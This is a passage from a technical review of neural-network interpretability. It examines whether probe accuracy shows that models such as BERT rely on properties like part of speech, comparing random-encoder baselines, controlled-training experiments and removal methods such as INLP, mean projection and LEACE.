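Here H_N(z) is the average number of bits needed to encode a new label using only the label frequencies in N examples, and H_N(z | h(x)) is the average number needed by a probe trained on the same N examples. The difference is zero when N is zero. It can become negative if the probe overfits, and it approaches the true mutual information as N grows, provided the probe is flexible enough to express the true relationship. Processing the sentence can increase this difference, so a trained encoder can score higher than the raw sentence. When Pimentel and Cotterell gave each word a fixed random vector, probes needed much more data to learn part of speech than they did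 with fastText, but in English they nearly caught up with enough data. Zhang and Bowman's random LSTMs showed the same dependence on the amount of labelled data.

Probing can compare encoders, and Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, make the comparison causal. They ask how much lower a probe's accuracy would be if the language model had trained on text produced by a different process, while the probe's task stayed the same. Because they intervene on the training data and measure the probe's accuracy, their result is about what training put into the representation, not what the head does with it.

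The same is true of every measure of how easily z can be extracted, because the models with heads A and B share a representation. This includes conditional probing, which controls for a correlated cue by measuring how much the representation adds to that cue (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026).

We can also change how easy z is to extract without changing how much the model relies on it. Let the representation be (0.01z, s), and let the head multiply the first coordinate by 200 and the second by 0.5. This model computes the same output as A. But a probe trained with a strong penalty on large weights would give the correct value of z a probability barely above one half, so z would count as hard to extract. If the representation is instead (100z, s) and we keep head B, z becomes very easy to extract, but the model still doesn't use it.

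How easily a property can be extracted may still predict fairly well whether a model relies on it. A head trained by gradient descent has much the same learning problem as a probe, so it should learn to use easily extracted properties more often. This fits a result by Lovering and colleagues, cited by Belinkov, in which models tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract, but the tendency has clear exceptions.

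Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. The model computes a vector for each image patch and one extra vector that gathers information from all the patches. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's vector with the one from the same patch in an image with a different count left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on these patches, but the same swap could change the model's answer from one to two. The lack of effect in the final layers is not very surprising, since few layers remain in which a patch could influence the answer. The effect in the middle layers is more informative, because a researcher guided by probe accuracy would have overlooked those vectors.

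*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, while interventions had their largest effect at a single early layer. But the interventions moved the representation along one direction, and in the second half of the network a probe using only that direction was just 68% accurate. In those layers, the property may have shifted to other directions and kept its influence.

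Even when a probe finds a direction that affects the output, its largest weights may not show which features are responsible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. It ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. On held-out statements, ablating features that ranked high in both flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only in alignment with the probe and 1.0% for random features.

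The shared features were selected partly for their effect on the answer, so the first difference is partly a result of that selection. The comparison with the probe's reading is stronger evidence. In the main experiment, ablating the probe-only features shifted that reading nearly five times as much as ablating the shared ones, but flipped fewer answers.

### What reliance could mean in a random encoder

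A pretrained language model predicts words well, and researchers can ask which properties its predictions depend on. They can also run causal tests on a fully random network, which doesn't predict anything well, but what they learn depends on which output they measure and what they compare it with.

Researchers could measure the random network's own untrained output, which depends on the input. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the invertibility proof extends from a language model's internal vectors to its output probabilities, so even an untrained model almost surely gives different probabilities for different inputs.

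A head with random weights can also depend on a particular property. Suppose we draw a head's weights on z and s at random from the same bell curve. Half of such heads will give z the larger weight, and removing z from the independent data will flip 50% of their predictions, just as it did for A. These heads rely on z in the sense defined earlier, but their reliance doesn't help them do anything.

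Measuring this output lets us compare the pretrained and random networks under the same intervention. If the pretrained network's output changes more, training has made the output more sensitive to the property. If the changes are equal, the pretrained model may still rely on the property, as the random heads do, but we have no evidence that training is the reason.

Alternatively, researchers could freeze the random encoder and train a new head on it, as in reservoir computing. If the combined system performs a task well, we can ask what its performance depends on, which may include properties the task doesn't require. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on a frozen encoder can use a correlated property even when the relevant features alone would give perfect accuracy. For example, if z and s always matched in the training data, a head trained to separate the two classes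 by the widest possible margin would weight them equally, although either would be enough.

The fair comparison is with a head of the same type, trained on the frozen pretrained encoder with the same task and data. It can show whether the pretrained representation leads a new head to rely more on the property. The two systems should also be about equally accurate before the intervention, because a head that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Both heads are newly trained, so this comparison can't show what the original pretrained model relies on.

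Finally, researchers could use random networks as a control for the intervention method. Suppose they search a pretrained model for a direction that encodes plurality, edit it, and find that the verb changes as predicted in 80% of sentences. They then repeat the whole procedure, including the search, on random networks. If it succeeds 80% of the time there too, the original result is not evidence of anything the model learned. This can happen when the search is flexible enough to produce the predicted verb changes even in an untrained network.

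The random-network control compares the method's success rate on the pretrained model with its success rate on a network that has learned nothing. If the two rates are equal, the pretrained model might still rely on plurality, but this method can't show it. Deleting random directions from the pretrained model would not reveal this problem, because that control leaves out the search.

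## Training experiments in which the need for a property is known

In the two-head example, we knew which head relied on the subject's number because we had chosen the weights. Researchers can't choose a trained network's weights this way, but they can choose its training data so that a property doesn't help with the task. If a probe still finds the property, that can't be because the property is useful for the task.

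### Inference without tense

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built natural language inference datasets in which a chosen property never varies. In this task, on which Conneau and colleagues had also trained an LSTM, the model judges how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, Ravichander and colleagues kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense is the same in every pair, it can't help a model tell one kind of pair from another. They built two more datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

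They trained four kinds of sentence encoder on each dataset and on an equally large sample of MultiNLI in which the property varies. One encoder adds up the word embeddings, and the other three are LSTMs that combine their word vectors in different ways. They then froze the encoders and trained a non-linear probe for the property. The probe's training and test sentences shared no target words.

The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent for the LSTM that averages its word vectors. The majority baseline is 50% throughout. In the last two columns, the encoders started from random word embeddings instead of pretrained ones.

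| Property | Pretrained embeddings, property varies | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random embeddings, property varies | Random embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. With pretrained embeddings, the largest drop for any encoder and property was 2.6 points. A probe can therefore reach about 80% accuracy on a property that was no use for the model's task.

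The comparison between the columns is of limited use because nobody has established that ordinary MultiNLI requires tense. If it doesn't, tense was unneeded in both conditions, and we would expect similar scores. Tense was also only nearly constant. The parser-based rules that sorted the sentences agreed with the existing tense labels 89% of the time.

A network can also rely on a property that its training task does not need, so these networks might respond to tense in other sentences even though it could not help them with their training task. Suppose a head adds w · z to one of its scores, where z is +1 for past tense and −1 for present. If every training sentence is in the past tense, this term always adds w, just as a constant would, so training need not bring w to zero. When the network later reads a present-tense sentence, the score shifts by 2w.

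### The share due to pretrained embeddings

Ravichander and colleagues suspected that the information the probes found came from the word embeddings. These came from GloVe, a method that learns word vectors from large amounts of text, so a probe on the encoder tested the effects of both GloVe's training and the encoder's own. They trained the encoders on all of MultiNLI, starting either from GloVe or from random embeddings, and let training update the embeddings in both cases. For the averaging LSTM, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.5% with GloVe and 61.4% with random embeddings.

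They attribute "a considerable component" of probing performance to the pretrained embeddings but don't give a percentage. We can calculate one from their scores by asking how much of the probe's margin over the majority baseline disappears without GloVe:

share = (accuracy with GloVe − accuracy with random embeddings) / (accuracy with GloVe − 50).

For the averaging LSTM on tense, this ratio is 21.1/32.5, or 65%. Across the four encoders, the ratio ranges from 47% to 70% for tense, 19% to 37% for subject number, and 31% to 42% for object number.

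When the encoders started from random embeddings and the property was constant, probes still scored between 61% and 71%. We can't credit this accuracy to the inference task, because random embeddings still identify words and the experiment has no untrained encoder to show how well a probe would score from word identity alone. The probes could not have memorized the target words, but for tense, the other verbs in a sentence may have revealed the answer.

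### A letter that carries no information

Real sentences contain too many correlated cues for anyone to be sure that a property is useless. Ravichander and colleagues therefore wrote an artificial version of the task, in which the premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, and the hypothesis follows if both start with the same letter. They inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings.

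An LSTM solved this task with 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. A probe predicted with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a c, against a majority baseline of 50.2%.

This is cleaner evidence than the tense experiment because c varies during training. If inserting a c changed the network's answer to a pair, one of the two answers would be wrong, and the network made no mistakes on 5,000 held-out pairs. The letter may have affected the network's confidence, but it is unlikely to have decided many answers.

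In other versions of the task, c helped predict the answer. When c appeared exactly in the pairs where the hypothesis follows, the probe scored 100%. When c appeared in every string that began with a, it was a partial guide to the answer. The probe then scored 91.1%, hardly more than when c was noise, so its accuracy could not distinguish a partly useful letter from a useless one.

Encoders with fewer hidden units solved the task equally well but made c harder to decode, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep such information. Making the probe larger did not reliably improve decoding.

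Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove the letter during training. They trained a second classifier to detect c, and trained the encoder to make that classifier fail. The classifier ended up scoring below the majority baseline. But as with linear removal, another probe could still detect the property. This new probe, trained afterwards, detected the random c with at least 94% accuracy at every penalty strength they tried.

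### Properties that training suppresses

The LSTM may have tracked c because of its training, or a random LSTM may track it too. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could separate these explanations because they probed networks before and after training. Each of their images shows a shape with a texture and a colour. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one of these features while the other two were uncorrelated with it.

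A linear probe could decode all three features from the upper layers of the untrained networks at well above chance. After training, the feature the task required was easier to decode, unless probe accuracy had already been 100%. The probe decoded the other two less accurately than before training, but still above chance. Some of the information a probe decodes from a trained network is therefore left over from the network's random initialization.

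Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which two features always predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, which matched how well a probe could decode each feature before training. Shape even became harder to decode from some layers of AlexNet than it had been before training, although shape alone was enough to solve the task.

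When two cues are equally good, training therefore seems to favour the one that can already be decoded from a network with random weights. The evidence for this preference comes from decodability, which doesn't measure how much the networks' answers depended on each cue.

### Putting random layers to work

We can also start from tasks that require a property and test whether a network with random layers can solve them. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze a transformer's middle layers at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which include vectors for words and positions, and the output layer, a matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction.

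The experiments used four tasks. One is addition modulo 199, which means finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 199. In another, the network receives up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and must output that marker's value. The other two are adding ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The table gives median test accuracy in percent over ten runs, for two-layer transformers with vectors of 1,024 numbers.

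| Task | Random layers, trained embeddings and output | Random layers and embeddings, trained output | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Finding a marker's value | 100.0 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 27.3 | 100.0 |
| Balanced parentheses | 100.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

Training only the output layer amounts to fitting a linear probe for the answer on a fully random encoder. For modular addition, this probe does no better than guessing. But a model with random layers drawn in the same way can reach perfect accuracy when its embeddings are also trained. Judging the random layers by the probe score alone would therefore badly underestimate what they can do.

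Perfect accuracy on the held-out sums also shows that a network depends on both numbers, whether or not its layers are random, because the correct sum depends on both. Accuracy alone doesn't show how the network represents them internally. Zhong and Andreas found that the trained embeddings placed the numbers in circles, as fully trained networks do on this task.

Their explanation is that the embeddings steer the network's activity into a small subspace where the random layers happen to compute the right function. Such a subspace is easier to find in a wide network. At a width of only 16, the random transformer's accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained transformer still reached 97.2%.

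These networks don't fit either kind of random encoder defined earlier. An embedding-preserving random encoder keeps embeddings that were trained with different layers, while Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings to work with the random layers.

In *No Training Required* (2019), Wieting and Kiela combined fixed, pretrained word embeddings into sentence vectors using only random parameters, then trained only the classifiers that took these vectors as input. They found that modern trained sentence encoders gained "surprisingly little" over the random ones. The encoder was already fixed when each classifier learned which properties to rely on.

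In theory, even this much training may be unnecessary. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a standard method that predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on similar ones. The prompt, like the trained parts around a random network, can therefore change what the network's output depends on.

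### What the language model learned and what the probe learned

A probe is trained on the property, so its accuracy reflects both what the language model learned and what the probe learned. Jin and Rinard use an artificial world whose rules they know exactly, and they separate the two by changing the rules behind the data.

Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million examples of programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program has six to ten actions, such as "move" and "turn left". Each example included the first grid, the last grid and the program, but not the grids in between. They used a probe to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action.

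Let M be the true rules and M′ a set in which three of the actions swap meanings, so that "turn right" makes the robot turn left, for instance. Write acc(A, B) for the probe's accuracy when the language model trained on rules A and the probe trained and tested on rules B. The part due to the language model's learning is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

This is a mediation analysis, which isolates the effect that passes through one route, here the language model's training data. Computing that effect directly would require training a second language model on M′. Jin and Rinard instead calculate acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), which requires only a second probe. If acc(M, M′) is at least as high as acc(M′, M), this difference can't exceed the true effect, so a positive result means the language model learned something about the hidden states. They argue that the condition holds because the two sets of rules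 are equally difficult.

The adjustment changed which result looked stronger. For states after six to ten actions, the largest probe was about 51% accurate, and the difference between the two sets of rules was about 15 points. For states after fewer or more actions, which never appeared in training as final states, accuracy rose to about 58%, but the difference fell to about seven points. More of that accuracy came from the probe's own computation.

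A fully random encoder has learned neither set of rules, so a probe on it should do about equally well with both, and the difference should be close to zero. Like a random baseline, the method therefore tests whether training produced what the probe finds, not whether the model relies on it. The model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks, but Jin and Rinard did not alter its representation of the robot's position and check whether the next action changed.

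The choice of M′ matters too. When they swapped only left and right turns, the difference was around zero, which they attributed to the robot's path usually being a mirror image of the original. M′ is also hard to define for a property like part of speech, and they ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" is an adverb.

### From small tasks to general pretraining

Most of these networks are small, and each learned a single narrow task. Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work, and *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* cautions that its trends may change as models grow. These limits are a good reason to doubt any estimate from these experiments of how often pretrained models encode properties they don't use. They matter less for the claim that probe accuracy doesn't establish use, because one clear counterexample is enough to support that claim.

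The results for random layers weaken on harder tasks. When Zhong and Andreas trained a smaller network to memorize 262,144 arbitrary associations, it retained 4.5% with random layers and 80.5% with full training. On simple children's stories, their random transformer reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses are roughly equivalent to choosing among fourteen and four equally likely words, respectively.

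How much worse language modelling gets depends on which parts of the model stay random. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) studied attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each word draws on earlier ones. In one model, they froze only the query and key weights, which compute those amounts from the words. In another, they fixed the attention pattern itself at random, so it was the same for every text. They trained everything else in both models.

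| Task | Standard transformer | Random query and key weights | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text (loss, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (loss, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Finding a marker's value (accuracy) | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews (accuracy) | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

Language modelling and retrieval results show that learned attention is necessary, although random query and key weights lower performance surprisingly little. A researcher who tested only sentiment would have concluded that learned attention is unnecessary.

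Results on modular addition also vary with the set-up. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), small transformers solved it perfectly with random attention and trained feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. With trained attention and ordinary random feed-forward layers, they got only 3.9% right. Zhong and Andreas had reached 100% with random attention and random feed-forward layers, perhaps because their network was wider.

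*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained language model, with a frozen random transformer whose layers have the same width. The random transformer did worse on copying and addition, and on a third task its training loss stayed at chance level throughout 50,000 steps. Random layers can support some computations, but pretrained layers seem to be more useful to the components trained around them.

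The main advantage of the small experiments, knowing whether a model needs a property, doesn't carry over to general pretraining. Almost any property of a sentence is of some use in predicting words across all kinds of text. Tense, for example, helps to predict the next verb. So researchers can't assume that BERT didn't need a given property.

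## Removing a property: amnesic probing and its successors

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting that property from its vectors and counting how many more words it then predicted incorrectly. They call this amnesic probing.

### How the deletion works

They used an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Take a property with two values and a linear probe for it with weight vector w. Apart from a constant, the probe's answer depends only on the product w · h, so INLP subtracts the part of the representation h that lies along w:

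h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w.

If w is (3, 4) and h is (2, 1), then w · h is 10 and w · w is 25. INLP subtracts 10/25, or 0.4, times w from h, which leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), and w · h′ is zero. After INLP does this to every word's vector, the probe gives the same answer for every word. The vectors whose product with w is zero make up the probe's null space, hence the algorithm's name. A probe for a property with twelve values has twelve weight vectors, and INLP removes all twelve in one round.

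One round is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along other directions. The whole test goes like this:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on BERT's frozen vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the probe's null space.
3. Repeat these two steps until a new probe scores within one percentage point of the majority baseline.
4. Pass the stripped vectors to BERT's word-prediction head and compare its accuracy with the original.

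Amnesic probing leaves BERT's weights unchanged. Elazar and colleagues wanted to study BERT as Google had released it, so they did not use adversarial training, which changes the encoder. Ravichander and colleagues had tried to remove the letter c with adversarial training.

### Random directions and gold labels

A large edit could hurt BERT's predictions regardless of what it removed, so Elazar and colleagues ran a control that deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. Sharma and colleagues ran the same kind of control.

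The removal might also take out other information that correlates with the property. To check this, "Amnesic Probing" attached a 32-number code for the word's correct ("gold") label to each stripped vector and retrained the head. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the earlier drop.

The gold-label control is hard to interpret because retraining alone improves accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues added the labels to intact vectors and retrained, accuracy rose three to four points above BERT's original 94%, so a full recovery would be about 97% or 98%. A retrained head might also learn to do the task without the missing information. Ruling this out would require retraining the head on the stripped vectors without labels.

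The table gives results in percent for the vectors after BERT's last layer. BERT's original word accuracy was 94.12% on the data for the first three properties and 94.00% on the data for the others. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After removal, with gold labels |
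|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Dependency labels | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

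Probes predict coarse part of speech and named entities about equally well, yet removing part of speech lowers word accuracy by 32.2 points and removing named entities lowers it by about 11. Removing phrase starts doesn't lower it, although a probe finds them 85% of the time. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with word accuracy after removal (about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation, but the individual cases show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that removing the property will have a large effect.

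We can't conclude that BERT relies on part of speech three times as much as on named entities. Every word has a part of speech, but only about 14% of the words in the data belong to a name. If removing named-entity information had harmed only the predictions of those words, accuracy couldn't have fallen by more than about 14 points. Elazar and colleagues also decline to rank the properties, because INLP removed a different number of directions for each.

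The result for dependency labels is weak evidence that BERT uses them. INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and deleting that many at random also lowered accuracy, to 12.31%. With so little of the vector left, BERT would fail whether or not it used dependency labels. Adding the gold labels back brought accuracy up to only 73.78%, so INLP must have removed much other information too.

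### Copying a visible word

In these experiments BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was largely copying, which is why BERT was right 94% of the time. To copy "table", the head needs a vector that identifies the word, and a word's identity largely determines its part of speech. Removing part of speech could therefore make "table" harder to distinguish from other words, even if BERT never uses part of speech to work out what fits in a gap.

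Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word masked, so that BERT had to infer it from the rest of the sentence and couldn't copy it. Removing coarse part of speech lowered word accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, a drop that copying can't explain, while the random control lowered it only to 54.55%. BERT lost 42% of its original accuracy, compared with 34% when the words were visible.

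The gold-label control is less useful here because it gives the new head information that BERT never had. The correct label identifies the part of speech of a hidden word, which BERT could only infer from context. With the labels, accuracy rose to 66.49%, well above the original 56.98%.

BERT's mistakes after the removal are better evidence. Its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners (words like "the"), but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final". They then ran a tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of predictions tagged as nouns or verbs rose from 200 before the removal to 3,982 after it. We would expect this if BERT needs part of speech to decide what kind of word belongs in a gap. Accuracy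 on determiners rose slightly in the random control, so the pattern doesn't come from deleting directions in general.

### The same property in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes for part of speech on BERT's late layers did not score significantly above probes on a hundred random reinitializations. Yet when Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from the last layer, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell by 32.2 points, compared with about 4.5 points when they removed random directions. If both results hold for the same layer and the same tags, BERT relies on a property that probes can read about as well from untrained networks.

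Both studies used the same version of BERT, but their data, tags and probes differed. The probing study used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories with finer tags, and logistic regression probes. Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 words from an English treebank, twelve coarse tags, and linear support vector machines, which are also linear classifiers. The difference in data size probably doesn't explain the near-tie, since Zhang and Bowman's random encoders came closer to trained ones as the probe got more data.

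The near-tie is the weaker part of this comparison because it is hard to reconcile with the large gaps other studies found between pretrained and fully random BERT. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 21 points, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra found one of 31 points with a linear probe. Settling the question would require running the probes and the removal on the same sentences, tags and layer.

A safer comparison uses Cao and colleagues' random encoder that keeps BERT's trained embeddings, which came within four points of pretrained BERT when probed for part of speech. Removing part of speech from BERT still reduced its word accuracy by a third, so the small probing gap was a poor guide to how much BERT relies on part of speech.

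### Harm to other properties

Some of that loss may be unrelated to part of speech, because removing a probe's direction can also damage correlated properties. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen. They also ran INLP on trained classifiers that they had set up, as far as they could, to ignore the property being removed.

Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions. The training examples were all alike in whether they contained such a word, so negation could not help the classifier. Kumar and colleagues then froze the classifier and used INLP to remove negation from its vectors, with data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to various degrees. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing unless the two were uncorrelated. On two tasks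 with Twitter posts, where the removed properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Under amnesic probing, each of these drops would have counted as evidence that the classifier used the property.

Holding a property constant in training doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores it, as the tense example in the previous section showed. Kumar and colleagues got firmer evidence from a synthetic task in which the classifier detected number words such as "fifteen" and the property was sentence length. They could lengthen or shorten a sentence and see directly whether the classifier's answer changed. In data where length matched the correct answer 80% of the time, they stopped INLP as soon as accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing the length moved the classifier's probabilities by about 25 points, more than before the removal, so INLP had made the classifier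 depend more on length.

The random-direction control would probably not catch this error. A few random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions mostly miss the ones the task needs, so deleting them would look harmless. The gold-label control is more likely to catch it, because giving a new head the label for whether a sentence contains "nobody" can't restore lost information about contradiction, except to the extent that the two are correlated. For coarse part of speech, the gold labels brought BERT back to 97.26%, which supports Elazar and colleagues' conclusion, though the retrained head may have compensated for other losses too.

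Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, make two objections to this line of criticism. They argue that the critics studied whether someone could train a model to use a property after its removal, whereas causal probing is meant to test whether an existing model already uses it. This objection doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' main experiments on INLP, in which the classifier was frozen. They also object that the critics tested only linear removal, so the criticism doesn't cover non-linear methods or edits that change a property's value. That is fair, but the criticism still applies to amnesic probing as Elazar and colleagues ran it, because they used linear removal.

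### Removing less with mean projection and LEACE

If INLP removes too much, a method that removes less should give a better estimate. INLP needs many rounds because a probe's weight vector doesn't usually point along the difference between class averages, such as the average noun and the average of the other words. These averages still differ after INLP projects out the weight vector, and the next probe can use the difference.

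Mean projection removes the difference directly. For each label i, it computes

w_i = (average vector of words with label i) − (average vector of all other words)

and projects out all of these directions at once. It needs only one round, for a reason we can derive. If p is the share of words with label i, the covariance between the representation and having that label is

p(1 − p) w_i.

Once every label has the same average, all these covariances are zero. Mean projection therefore gives the same linear guarantee as *LEACE*, at least on the words used to compute the averages, though its edit may be larger.

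Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated amnesic probing with all three methods for part of speech and dependency labels. They could not obtain the data for the other properties. They report a single run but say that repeated runs gave similar results. The table shows BERT's word accuracy in percent after each removal, followed by its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions instead.

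| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Word visible (94.12 before removal)* | | | | | | |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Dependency labels | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| *Word masked (56.98 before removal)* | | | | | | |
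| Coarse part of speech | 33.29 | 54.29 | 48.56 | 56.87 | 50.44 | 56.74 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.94 | 4.67 | 34.20 | 56.69 | 37.60 | 56.58 |
| Dependency labels | 16.96 | 9.24 | 44.61 | 56.70 | 48.20 | 56.54 |

In this re-run with the words visible, removing coarse part of speech lowered the model's accuracy by 7.3 points with mean projection, 3.9 with LEACE and 21 with INLP. The drop with INLP was 32 points in the original experiment. All three methods brought a linear probe close to the majority baseline or below it, so the loss of linearly readable part of speech can't explain why INLP does more damage. The extra damage must come from removing other information, or traces of part of speech that can only be decoded non-linearly.

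BERT still appears to rely on part of speech. When the words are masked, the gentler removals lower performance by between 6.5 and 8.4 points, while their random controls lower it by at most a quarter of a point. But the original 32-point drop is a poor estimate of how much BERT relies on part of speech.

The size of the edit doesn't explain the harm done by mean projection. The random controls for mean projection and LEACE may be too easy to beat, because twelve random directions out of 768 carry much less of each vector than the directions between class averages do. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' measurements allow a stricter comparison with INLP's random control, which deleted 240 directions in the masked setting. That control left the vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to the originals, where 1 would mean that their direction had not changed, while mean projection left them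 at 0.88. The random deletion therefore changed the vectors more, yet it lowered performance by only 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for mean projection.

The gentler removals also affect the same kinds of word as before. Mean projection and LEACE each lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points. On nouns, accuracy fell by five points with mean projection and rose by about one with LEACE. The sample seems to have been small, since every figure for conjunctions is a multiple of 20%, but the pattern agrees with the one Elazar and colleagues found in a much larger sample. A model may rely heavily on part of speech for a few kinds of word even when removing it lowers average accuracy by only a few points.

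Removing fine part-of-speech tags lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points when words are visible, far more than removing coarse tags. Fine tags separate singular nouns from plural ones and past-tense verbs from present-tense ones, so removing them should make "key" and "keys" harder to tell apart. Removing dependency labels, which INLP had been unable to test properly, lowers accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and seven with LEACE.

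For fine tags and dependency labels, INLP did less harm than its random control, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link in these cases. But the control removed much more of the representation than INLP did. With visible words, INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels from a space of 768 dimensions. Removing 768 independent directions would have left nothing, but the stripped vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to the originals, so many of the directions must have overlapped. Random directions rarely overlap this much, so removing 779 of them deletes everything. In the masked setting, INLP removed 900 directions for fine tags but reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 440.

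A fair control would remove as many independent dimensions as INLP does. Without one, the comparison for fine tags and dependency labels is evidence neither for nor against reliance. The mismatch makes the result for coarse tags more convincing, because the random control removed slightly more independent dimensions than INLP in the masked setting and still did far less harm. INLP's 240 directions removed 210 independent dimensions in that setting.

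Dobrzeniecka and colleagues expected little from the properties they could not re-run, on the grounds that INLP had not given clear results for them. That is true of phrase boundaries, at least with the words visible. But the result for named entities was clear. When Elazar and colleagues removed named-entity information, word accuracy was 83.14%, compared with 92.56% for the random control. We don't know how much of that difference would remain with LEACE, so the contrast between part of speech and named entities still depends on INLP alone.

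### What removal leaves behind

Removal can also fail by leaving behind too much information about the property. In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on them. When the words were visible, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual after a removal from any of the first seven layers. The later layers had used information that INLP left in place to make the property linearly readable again. The probes scored 17 to 46 points lower after removals from the second half of the network.

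Removing a property from an early layer may therefore have little effect, even if BERT relies on the property, because later layers restore it. Finding no effect in the last layer is also ambiguous. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries before the last layer, and in the masked setting they found that removing them had the largest effects in layers five to seven.

The layer where removing a property does the most harm can also differ from the layer where probes are most accurate. When the words were masked, removing part of speech did the most harm around layer three and in layer twelve, although probes could decode it accurately only towards the end of the network.

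Canby and colleagues measure both kinds of failure. Completeness is how fully an intervention removes or changes its target, and intervention selectivity is how far it leaves other properties alone. Their test case has the same structure as the two-head example. BERT must choose the form of a masked verb. The target property is the subject's grammatical number, and the property that should stay the same is the number of another noun just before the masked verb.

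They train separate "validation" probes on sentences sampled so that the two numbers are independent, then apply these probes to the edited vectors. After a perfect removal, a validation probe should give each of the k possible values the same probability. They therefore define the completeness of a removal as

completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × distance from equal probabilities,

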